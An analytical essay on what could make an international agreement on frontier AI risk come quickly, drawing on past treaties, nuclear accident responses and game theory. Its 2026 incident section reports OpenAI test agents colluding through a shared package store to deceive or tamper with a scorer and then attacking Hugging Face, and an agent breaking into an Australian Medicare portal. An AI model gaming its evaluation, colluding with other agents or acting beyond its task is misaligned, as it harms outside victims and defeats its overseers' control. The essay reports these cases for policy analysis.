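# Conditions for a Fast International Agreement on Frontier AI Risk

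## What counts as a fast agreement, and how long past ones took

An international agreement on frontier AI would commit several governments to common rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and those close behind them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. One such model can write software, answer questions about biology and summarise a contract. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A company trains a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over text and other data until the model's internal numbers, called parameters, give useful results. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next, which makes it awkward to write rules for frontier AI.

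In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England declared that frontier AI poses particular safety risks, and named misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. Several of these risks cross borders. An attacker in one country can use a model hosted in a second to break into networks in a third, and Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. A pathogen made with a model's help would spread wherever people travel. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Experts disagree about how likely this is and how soon it could happen, but a system able to copy itself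 could run on computers anywhere. AI could also lead to military escalation without any crime or malfunction. Two governments that each fear the other's lead may rush AI into their forces before they understand it, or automated systems on both sides may react to each other faster than commanders can step in.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists three reasons why researchers prefer common rules to national ones. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably require countries to cooperate. No country can keep the harms from AI inside its borders. And competition between states could lead each of them to neglect safety. Competition is the clearest reason to seek an agreement rather than rely on good national laws, because a government that would accept strict rules alongside its rival may well refuse to accept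 them alone. Some researchers in the review doubt that common rules are feasible soon, because the United States, China and the European Union take such different approaches.

### The forms an agreement can take

A treaty, which may also be called a convention, agreement or protocol, creates legal duties for the states that join it. A government usually joins by signing the treaty and later ratifying it, often after a vote in its legislature. The treaty enters into force, and begins to bind its parties, once it meets a condition set in its text, typically a certain number of ratifications. Most of the proposals for firm limits on AI that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would set those limits in a treaty, and some of these would also have a new international organisation monitor and enforce it.

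In a framework convention, states first accept general aims and a procedure, then add detailed duties through later protocols. The ozone agreements followed this pattern. LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* explains that the Vienna Convention of March 1985 set out principles, which the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 turned into binding regulations. The Council of Europe used the form in 2024 for the first binding international treaty on AI, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A framework convention lets governments settle what they are ready to settle, but the first step may commit them to very little. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, two legal scholars who favour a framework convention for AI, advise listing the intended protocols at the outset, with a timetable for negotiating each.

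The Bletchley text is a legally non-binding declaration, a kind of agreement that governments can finish at a single summit. A bilateral understanding involves only two states and may or may not be legally binding. One example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Under some proposals for AI, the United States and China would reach such an understanding first, and other states would join later.

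A standards body writes rules for states to put into their own law and then assesses whether they have done so, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed a similar International AI Organisation, which would certify states that meet its standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, which could give states an economic reason to follow the rules even without a treaty behind them.

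Declarations and standards don't need ratification, so governments can conclude them sooner. They don't necessarily change anyone's behaviour sooner, and calling an agreement "fast" tends to obscure that difference.

### Four intervals

The time an agreement takes has at least four parts: from the first warning to the start of talks, from the start of talks to signature, from signature to entry into force, and from entry into force to changed conduct. An agreement can be quick in one part and very slow in another.

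*Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025) suggests that short negotiations often follow a long period of preparation, which is easy to overlook. Bennett studied ten treaties and interviewed 21 negotiators and other arms control experts. For most of the treaties, somebody had worked on the technical definitions or the means of checking compliance for years, sometimes decades, before official negotiations began. Proposals then had to wait for favorable political conditions. Bennett chose the treaties partly for their success, so they cannot show how often such preparation failed.

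The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which outlaws anti-personnel landmines, is the standard example of fast negotiation. Its preamble refers to a declaration made at Ottawa on 5 October 1996 that urged states to negotiate a ban (UNHCR copy). Germany hosted a meeting on verification in April 1997. In June, representatives of 154 countries met in Brussels, where 97 governments called for a formal conference based on an Austrian draft. The conference opened in Oslo on 1 September, and 89 states adopted the treaty on 18 September, according to the chronology at lagen.nu. The treaty opened for signature in Ottawa on 3 December, and 122 governments signed that month, according to CMAC's *Anti-Personnel Landmines*. It entered into force on 1 March 1999.

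The negotiation took eighteen days, fourteen months, or just under two and a half years, depending on when one starts and stops counting. None of these figures includes the campaign before 1996 or the time the treaty gives its members to comply, which is four years for destroying stockpiles and ten for clearing mined land.

The Ottawa Process produced a landmine ban quickly, but without the United States. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, compared the mood in Oslo to a big family reunion, and the delegates who had come to agree went ahead without the others. The American delegation withdrew after the conference rejected its proposals. The Arms Control Association reported that Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, said the states in favour of a ban would not agree to just anything to secure American participation. The text they adopted was also short, with few of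 the verification provisions that other major arms control treaties contain. A landmine ban can still achieve a good deal without the United States, because so many other armies held mines. But frontier AI development is concentrated in a handful of countries, so an agreement that left out the leading ones would fail to achieve most of its purpose.

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea took much longer, about 15 years from the first proposal to the end of negotiations. On 1 November 1967 Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, asked the General Assembly for an international regime for the seabed. The conference that followed opened on 3 December 1973 and lasted nine years. Its subject had grown to include every use of the oceans, and some 160 states took part. Treves, in *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, notes that the conference began without a basic draft. It proceeded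 by consensus and treated the whole text as a package, so that a state could accept a clause it disliked in return for others it wanted. Treves judges the procedure both necessary and lengthy, because so many interests cut across the usual blocs.

States signed the convention on 10 December 1982, but it did not enter into force for nearly twelve years. Industrialised countries objected to its regime for deep-sea mining, the subject Pardo had raised. In July 1994, after four years of informal consultations, the General Assembly adopted changes that these countries could accept.

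States can change their conduct before a treaty enters into force. According to the United Nations (1998), 66 countries already claimed a 12-mile territorial sea when the Law of the Sea conference began, while 25 kept to the traditional three miles, and the 12-mile limit won wider acceptance as the talks went on. A treaty may therefore partly record a change that is already under way.

Treaty drafters also have some control over the wait between signature and entry into force. The Law of the Sea Convention required sixty ratifications and then twelve months, while the Mine Ban Treaty required forty ratifications. The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which followed the Chernobyl disaster, required the consent of three states and then thirty days.

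### The dates

| Agreement | Warning or call | Talks begin | Text signed or adopted (time since talks began) | Entry into force (time since signature) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | No single date | 12 November 1921 | 6 February 1922 (3 months) | 17 August 1923 (18 months) |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | March 1954 | 31 October 1958; final round 15 July 1963 | 5 August 1963 (4 years 9 months; 3 weeks from the final round) | 10 October 1963 (2 months) |
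| Chernobyl conventions: Early Notification | 26 April 1986 | 21 July 1986 | 26 September 1986 (2 months) | 27 October 1986 (1 month) |
| Chernobyl conventions: Assistance | 26 April 1986 | 21 July 1986 | 26 September 1986 (2 months) | 26 February 1987 (5 months) |
| Montreal Protocol | June 1974 | December 1986 | 16 September 1987 (9 months) | 1 January 1989 (15 months) |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 5 October 1996 | 1 September 1997 | Adopted 18 September 1997; signed from 3 December 1997 (3 months) | 1 March 1999 (15 months) |
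| Law of the Sea Convention | 1 November 1967 | 3 December 1973 | 10 December 1982 (9 years) | 16 November 1994 (11 years 11 months) |
| Financial Action Task Force | No single date | July 1989 | First recommendations, April 1990 (9 months) | None; not a treaty |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | March 2020 | December 2021 | Adopted 20 May 2025 (3 years 5 months); not yet open for signature | Not in force |

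Small errors in such dates can change how long an agreement seems to have taken. ECOLEX's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, an entry in a database of environmental law, says the convention entered into force in October 1987. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* gives October 1986, and the agency is the depositary, the body that keeps the official text and the list of parties. The error makes the time from adoption to entry into force thirteen months instead of one. The Option Space, a newsletter that has compared historical crises with a possible AI crisis, says the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties entered into force in 1969. States adopted it that year, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. Even a United Nations page gives two dates for the Law of the Sea Convention's entry into force,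 14 November 1994 in Treves's introduction and 16 November in the procedural history.

Where accounts differ, the table follows the official record. The final dates for the Mine Ban Treaty match those in the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* (2000). The NUS Centre for International Law takes its entry-into-force date for the Montreal Protocol from the United Nations Treaty Collection. The table uses the commonly cited dates for the Washington treaty, the test ban, the Assistance Convention and the task force, and for the opening of the Chernobyl and Montreal talks.

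States usually sign an agreement soon after it is adopted, but they cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the products developed from them (PAHO, *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement*, 2025). Negotiators now aim to have the annex ready by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

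### How quick is quick enough

An agreement can reasonably be called fast if it takes about two years or less, counted from the start of talks to entry into force or, where there is no treaty, to the adoption of working rules. The Washington treaty, both Chernobyl conventions, the Mine Ban Treaty and the task force's first recommendations were all fast by this standard. The Montreal Protocol missed the two-year limit by a few weeks. The test ban took three months counted from its final round of talks, but almost five years counted from the first. The Law of the Sea Convention took 21 years, and the Pandemic Agreement has already taken five.

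Two years is fast for an international agreement, but AI systems can change greatly in that time. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By the end of 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If negotiators had opened talks in early 2025 with the models then available in mind, and had met the two-year benchmark, they would now be bringing rules into force for very different systems.

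Many proposals for an AI agreement rest on a compute threshold, a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. Their authors expect the threshold to go out of date as training methods improve. One draft treaty would have its members review the figure at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, argue for revising it as often as every couple of months. Signing an agreement quickly is therefore of limited use unless its terms can also be amended quickly. The Law of the Sea Convention has no quick way to do this, and Treves calls its amendment rules extremely difficult to apply.

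Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. A framework convention or a standards body eases this dilemma somewhat, because states can first agree on how they will make decisions and then revise the details as they learn.

Seven conditions recur in explanations of why some agreements came quickly and in proposals for a fast one on AI. An accident, attack or discovery that makes a risk obvious can push the subject to the top of many governments' agendas at once. Rival powers need to see a common interest in restraint, or the states that matter most will not join. An existing institution with experts, members and a draft agreement can save the years it would take to found one. Companies that expect to gain from common rules, or to lose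 little, have less reason to lobby against them. Shared technical standards let every state measure compliance in the same way. Chokepoints, the stages of a supply chain with very few suppliers, give governments a practical place to apply control. Narrow terms that each side can check allow states to agree even when they do not trust one another.

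## Visible failures and harm across borders

A serious accident can alert every government to a danger in the same week, but most accidents do not lead to treaties. Explanations of why some do usually start with John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied how subjects reach the US federal government's agenda. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials and the public come to see a condition as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of leader, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. Occasionally the three meet, and a policy window opens for a short time. People who already have a proposal and are willing to push it, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, can then get it adopted.

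An accident acts mainly on the problem stream. It may also change the public mood, but the proposal has to come from somewhere else. An international agreement also needs favourable politics in several countries at once, which an account of one government hardly has to consider. Nearly every success can be described in hindsight as a policy window, so the idea is more useful for comparing similar accidents that had different results. Nuclear power has had three such accidents, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body in Vienna, existed at the time of all three.

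### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and partly melted. Fischer writes in a history of the IAEA that the containment structure let out no significant radiation and that the accident injured nobody. But it was the first major accident at a civilian nuclear plant, and it frightened people throughout the Western world. About 140,000 people left the area voluntarily. That year, buyers worldwide ordered eight nuclear plants and cancelled fourteen earlier orders.

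Within the United States, there clearly was an opportunity for reform. A presidential commission issued a report, and the federal regulator tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and circulates incident reports.

No treaty followed the accident, although Fischer's account suggests that it had exposed a gap in international law. With the help of national experts, the IAEA's staff drew up recommendations on prompt notification of accidents and on mutual assistance, and the director general, Sigvard Eklund, proposed an international convention on each. The agency's board of governors rejected both conventions and decided that clear guidelines would suffice. Several governments with large nuclear industries, including France, West Germany, Canada and Britain, stressed that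 safety was a national responsibility. The board welcomed a bigger safety programme, provided that voluntary contributions paid for it that year.

Both the gap and the remedy were known in 1979, but the political will to act was missing because no government had yet suffered from a neighbour's failure to warn it.

The voluntary programmes did grow. The IAEA wrote its guidelines on assistance and on the exchange of information in 1983 and 1984. From 1982, governments could ask it for a team of experts to spend about three weeks reviewing how a plant was run. A scheme for reporting incidents began among Western countries in 1980, and the IAEA opened it to its other members in 1983. The agency had wanted such a scheme for years but had met resistance, apparently because reports might contain proprietary information or make a manufacturer look bad.

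### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of its emergency power supply, and the Soviet government did not tell other countries at the time.

The next day, instruments in Sweden began to register rising radiation, but no one acted on the readings yet. At about 10 a.m. on 28 April, the Forsmark nuclear plant, north of Stockholm, reported a problem to the country's radiation authority. Employees who had walked across contaminated ground outside had set off the monitors at the gate as they left. The managers suspected their own plant and evacuated most of the staff. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes the next three hours. A research centre 200 km down the coast also reported abnormal levels, as did Finland and Denmark. Sweden's defence research institute ran a network of air samplers that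 it had designed to check compliance with nuclear test bans. The mixture of radioactive substances on a Stockholm filter showed that there had been a reactor accident. Weather data showed that the air had come from the direction of Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about 1 p.m. the scientists had ruled out every Swedish reactor and had a short list of Soviet sites that included Chernobyl.

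When the Scandinavian governments asked Moscow for an explanation, Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened, according to Time. At 9 p.m., almost 68 hours after the explosion, a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement.

The harm abroad was easy to measure. Around the Swedish towns of Gävle and Sundsvall, the highest deposits of radioactive caesium were more than a hundred times the average left by all past weapons tests. Farmers had to keep their cows indoors where the grass exceeded the limits. Much of the reindeer meat from the worst areas contained over thirty times the permitted level, which threatened the main livelihood of the Sami. The damage was far worse in the Soviet Union, where the authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year and 28 patients died of radiation sickness within three months. But the harm abroad gave other governments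 their own grievance, which was largely about the delay.

In early May Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, went to Moscow on his own initiative and at the Soviet government's invitation. He was the first foreigner to inspect the Chernobyl site, which he viewed from the air. On 21 May the IAEA's board decided to have two conventions drafted, on subjects it had declined to put into treaties after Three Mile Island. Experts from 62 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, worked on the texts in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and adopted both by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members approved them at a special session in September. Fischer calls this a speed record for agreements between governments.

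Soviet experts gave their frank account of the accident, including the reactor's defects, at a review meeting held from 25 to 29 August, ten days after the drafting of the conventions had ended. INSAG, a group of nuclear safety experts, later shifted much of the blame from the operators to the design. Governments could write the conventions without knowing why the reactor had exploded, as long as they knew whose it was and that its owner had kept quiet.

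#### What the conventions require

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, applies when an accident at a civilian or military nuclear facility releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and affect safety in another state. The state responsible must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, and say what happened, when and where. It must then supply what it knows about the cause, the size and composition of the release, the weather, its own measurements and its protective measures. Each party must also name a contact point available at all hours. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins.

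Under the Assistance Convention, a state that needs help after a nuclear accident can ask any other party for it, wherever the accident began. That party must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. The IAEA passes on requests, keeps a record of available experts and equipment, and coordinates the help if the requesting state wants it to.

#### What they left out

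The duty to notify does not cover nuclear weapons accidents or tests. Iran's delegate wanted to include them and complained that two countries had blocked every version that did. Sweden's delegate accepted the omission "only with the greatest reluctance". As a compromise, the convention lets states report other accidents voluntarily, and delegates from China, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union indicated that their governments would report nuclear weapons accidents.

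The trigger for notification is also weak. Italy's delegate objected that the state where the accident happened would decide whether the release would reach other countries and whether it would matter there. The Swiss delegate proposed a simpler test, under which a state would have to notify others whenever it took measures to protect its own population. That test would have required early notification of Chernobyl, because it didn't depend on predicting where the wind would carry the release. The final text kept the vaguer standard and did not define it.

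Neither convention contains a rule on how to build or run a reactor. The IAEA's board decided in 1974 that the agency's safety codes would be recommendations, and it rejected binding rules again in the 1980s. A treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants took much longer. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1998), a conference in September 1991 led to a request for a draft, and an expert group met seven times. States signed the Convention on Nuclear Safety in September 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after Chernobyl. It left out detailed standards and relied on states to review one another's reports.

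Governments quickly agreed on what to do after the next accident but were slow to agree on how to prevent it, which would have meant letting outsiders judge their power stations. As of 1998, no state had formally invoked the Early Notification Convention. Brazil used the Assistance Convention after a radiological accident in Goiânia in 1987, when the convention had been in force for less than a year.

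### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Fukushima and Chernobyl both rank at 7, the highest level, on the international scale for nuclear accidents. Many people were willing to use the accident to push for change. The Diplomatic Courier reported that France's president, Nicolas Sarkozy, who was chairing the G8 that year, pressed for deep reforms of the international safety rules. The IAEA called a ministerial conference for June.

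The result was the non-binding IAEA Action Plan on Nuclear Safety. One of its twelve areas concerned international law and, according to an IAEA legal officer, mainly emphasized carrying out existing treaties effectively. By 2011 states already had duties to give warning, answer requests for help and report on the safety of their plants. A new treaty would have had to cover matters that governments had kept out of the earlier ones, such as binding standards and compulsory inspection.

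### What the comparison can separate

| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to other states | None of note | Serious, across much of Europe | Slight |
| Source of the release | Known at once | Traced to Soviet territory within hours of the Swedish alarm | Known at once |
| Treaty duty to notify and assist | None | None | In place since 1986–87 |
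| International result | Guidelines and voluntary programmes | Two binding conventions | Non-binding action plan |

Harm to other states is the best-supported explanation. After both Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, the law had the same gap, the IAEA was available, and its staff wanted conventions. The board agreed only after Chernobyl, when fallout had landed on other countries. But Chernobyl also killed people, which Three Mile Island did not. By 1986 the Soviet leadership had begun to favour more openness, and the agency had spent part of the intervening years writing guidelines on the subjects of the conventions. Any of these differences could have contributed to the agreement.

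The effect of a gap in the law is harder to assess. Unlike with Chernobyl, the main treaties already existed when the Fukushima accident happened, and little of the harm reached other countries. Either difference could explain why governments agreed only to an action plan. The comparison with 1979 shows that a legal gap alone is not enough to produce an agreement.

The three cases cannot show whether a clear cause matters, because nobody doubted for long where the radiation came from in any of them. It is reasonable to think it does, since Moscow could have kept denying the accident if Swedish scientists had been unable to rule out their own reactors. But that argument rests on common sense, and testing it would require an accident whose origin stayed in dispute.

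### The AI incidents of 2026

#### Hugging Face

Most people who mention an AI "warning shot" now mean an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. On 8 July, the company launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

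Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat, and noticed that a shared store of software packages showed traces of other agents. They turned it into a message board, where about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days. The agents soon worked out how to generate the proof the exercises asked for, but believed the automatic scorer would also read their records to see how they had obtained it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. The agents set up large joint projects to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and on 11 July one of these grew into an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models. About 700 agents took part, mainly, it seems, to find out how the scorer worked. Some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack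 was outside their task, but joined in anyway.

OpenAI has said that the agents were its own, so responsibility is as certain here as at Chernobyl. There is also good evidence of what the agents were trying to do, because Wijk and colleagues had access to about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. But the investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises, covered only the week around the attack, and relied for much of the reading on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact their report, although they say that it removed nothing important without saying so. It is still not known why training produced models that behave like this. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, which The Decoder reports would need access to the models, staff and training data.

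The direct victim was one company, based, like OpenAI, in the United States. Like Three Mile Island, the attack was alarming, well documented and mostly domestic. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test environment. The official response has also been largely domestic. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had built AI without adequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The main international step came in September, when the United States proposed to China a channel for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security.

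#### The Medicare portal

A smaller incident resembles Chernobyl more closely. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

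This incident had an identified source in one country, a victim in another, and a delay of about three months, compared with Moscow's delay of under three days. It also exposed a specific gap, because no treaty required either OpenAI or the American government to warn Australia. But it caused no damage. Australia is planning tighter rules of its own in response, and no group of governments has met to draft a notification convention because of the incident.

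The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl reactor and knew what had happened to it. With AI, a private company has the information first, and its government may know no more than anyone else. Under an AI convention modelled on the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, states would therefore also have to require companies to report to them before promising to inform one another.

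#### The autumn attacks

In September, people using AI agents began attacking computer systems in much larger numbers. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) relays a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre of "a marked rise", with attackers using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month.

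These attacks did more harm in more countries than either of the OpenAI incidents, so they ought to count for most on the test that the nuclear cases support best. But it is hard to attribute them to a single cause, because many perpetrators used many models and might have carried out some of the attacks without AI. The Japanese figures show a sharp rise in breaches but not how many involved AI, although observers think many did. The British agency considered the methods faster and cheaper than before rather than new, and said good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Governments cannot ask any one foreign ministry to explain the whole wave. They have issued warnings and told organisations to patch their systems, and the FBI issued another warning on 5 December about attacks on critical infrastructure in several parts of the world. This advice is probably right for now,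 but it doesn't lead towards an agreement.

#### The November outages

In mid-November a run of failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. Nautilus reported that the failures increased fears of AI-powered attacks. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of an attack or of any link between the failures, according to the Associated Press in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026). AI was indirectly involved, however, because organisations were hurrying to repair flaws it had found. Hasty repairs can themselves break things, and the US director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the NSA's outage.

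In 1986, Swedish investigators used an air filter and a weather map to rule out their country's reactors as the source of the Chernobyl fallout within hours. No comparable test exists for a failed computer network. Investigators may need weeks to tell an attack from a bad update, and longer to establish whether an AI system was involved. If governments rushed into an agreement in response to an AI attack that turned out not to have happened, the correction would damage the case for that agreement, and perhaps for the next one.

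#### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not disclose the algorithms or the methods. The companies informed the US government first, and say that the public faces no immediate threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the finding was real and concerned algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

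The only harm so far has been to holders of Bitcoin, whose price fell. The disclosure is evidence of a capability, and in that way resembles the discovery of the ozone hole, which alarmed governments before most of the damage had occurred. The evidence is good, because two companies reached similar results separately and a foreign agency confirmed them, but governments that Washington has not briefed have to take it on trust. Each country can also adopt the newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, which the companies say the weaknesses do not affect. Three days before the announcement, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to these standards faster. A country that replaces its own encryption is protected whatever its neighbours do, so this problem creates less need for a treaty than fallout did, though the next capability to appear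 in a laboratory may have no remedy that countries can adopt alone.

None of the year's events both caused large harm abroad and had a single known source. The autumn attacks met only the first condition, and the Medicare breach only the second. If a future incident meets both, the nuclear record suggests that governments could quickly agree on a duty to notify and assist. The record gives much less reason to expect quick agreement on how companies may train or test their models, since the equivalent rules for reactors took another decade.

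### Whether a failure could make matters worse

Some people doubt that a visible failure would help at all, because evidence that AI is dangerous is also evidence that it is powerful, and a government may respond by trying harder to get ahead. The cryptographic disclosure could prompt this response. A state able to read its rivals' communications would gain a large advantage, and a rival that suspects this has a reason to build the same capability.

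The months after the Hugging Face attack give this worry some support. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation to slow the training of new models, but according to Nautilus the American and Chinese governments have so far refused. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a 12 September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a slowdown and also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Four days earlier, American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, expected little change in the competition even if the two governments set up an alert system. But both countries were already racing before July, and it is hard to find anything in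 their conduct since then that the attack made worse. The evidence so far is consistent with the attack having had little effect on the race in either direction.

Rivals may also decline to learn from each other's accidents. Fischer writes that the Soviet nuclear industry seems to have learned little from Three Mile Island, although Western and many developing countries took it seriously. Soviet authorities also did little about earlier accidents at home with the type of reactor that later exploded at Chernobyl. Beijing could likewise see a serious failure at an American AI company as a problem with American companies, and Washington could see a failure at a Chinese company the same way.

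The other danger is bad rules, because legislators working quickly tend to aim at the accident they have just seen. Rules written after July might require stricter isolation of test environments, which would do nothing about criminals using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The drafters of the Convention on Nuclear Safety left the IAEA's technical codes out of the treaty partly because they feared freezing standards that were bound to change, and AI changes much faster than reactor design. This is a good argument against putting technical detail into a hurried treaty, but a weaker one against a duty to notify, which doesn't depend on how the technology works and would be a small burden if it turned out to be unnecessary.

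Rules can also make failures harder to see. Fallout set off alarms in Sweden without Moscow's cooperation, but AI incidents often come to light because a company discloses them. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Wijk and colleagues admit that while writing their report they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. If disclosure mainly brings lawsuits and bad publicity, companies have a reason to disclose less, much as concern for reactor manufacturers' reputations once hindered incident reporting. Compulsory reporting would reduce that temptation, provided the penalty for hiding an incident was clearly worse than the penalty for having one.

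## Agreement between rival powers

Two rival governments can agree on a mutual limit when each would rather stop together than race, and each believes that the other would too. A visible failure may persuade both that the race is dangerous, but the failure will not be enough if either still expects to win or thinks the other will cheat.

### When restraint suits both sides

Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to restrain a weapons programme or race ahead. The numbers below rank the four possible outcomes for each country from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first.

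| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both countries like joint restraint best, so once both are holding back, neither gains by starting to race. But holding back alone is the worst outcome, and A will risk it only if it is fairly sure that B will hold back too. If we treat the ranks as payoffs and let p be A's estimate of the probability that B restrains, restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p to A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint is therefore better for A when p is above one half, and inspections help by raising p.

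Now suppose that A expects to win. B's rankings stay the same, but A prefers an open race to joint restraint.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |

Suppose one power, A, does better by racing whatever its rival, B, does. B can see this, so it races as well. Talks then fail even with a draft agreement and inspectors on offer, because A doesn't want the outcome that the inspectors would protect. B can get an agreement only by changing A's mind about the race or by offering A something it wants in another field, such as trade.

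Many rivalries lie somewhere between the two tables. In the prisoner's dilemma, each country would most like to race while the other holds back, but would rather both hold back than both race. A deal is possible there if countries that cheat can expect to be caught and penalized.

Some invented figures show what can move a government from one table to the other. Suppose A values joint restraint at 50, winning at 100 and losing at 0, and the expense of racing takes 10 off either result. If A gives itself an even chance of winning, the race is worth 40 and A prefers restraint. If A puts its chance at 80%, the race is worth 70 and A prefers to race. Now suppose the race might end in a disaster for everyone. If A regards disaster as no worse than losing, the probability of disaster must exceed 25% before A prefers restraint. If A counts disaster as a loss of 100, about 11% is enough. A government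 that is confident of beating its rival can therefore still come to prefer restraint, if it comes to see the race as dangerous or expensive enough.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Expense was a major reason the rival naval powers negotiated in 1921. The United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning large new fleets of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States could probably have won the race, since it had the largest economy and Congress had approved a huge building programme in 1916. But Congress no longer wanted to pay for it, and passed a resolution by Senator William Borah asking the president to negotiate cuts with the other two. Britain had heavy war debts, and Japan was spending close to a third of its national budget on its navy. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* attributes the treaty to this shift in incentives, since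 the British could no longer afford to compete and the Americans had little need for more ships.

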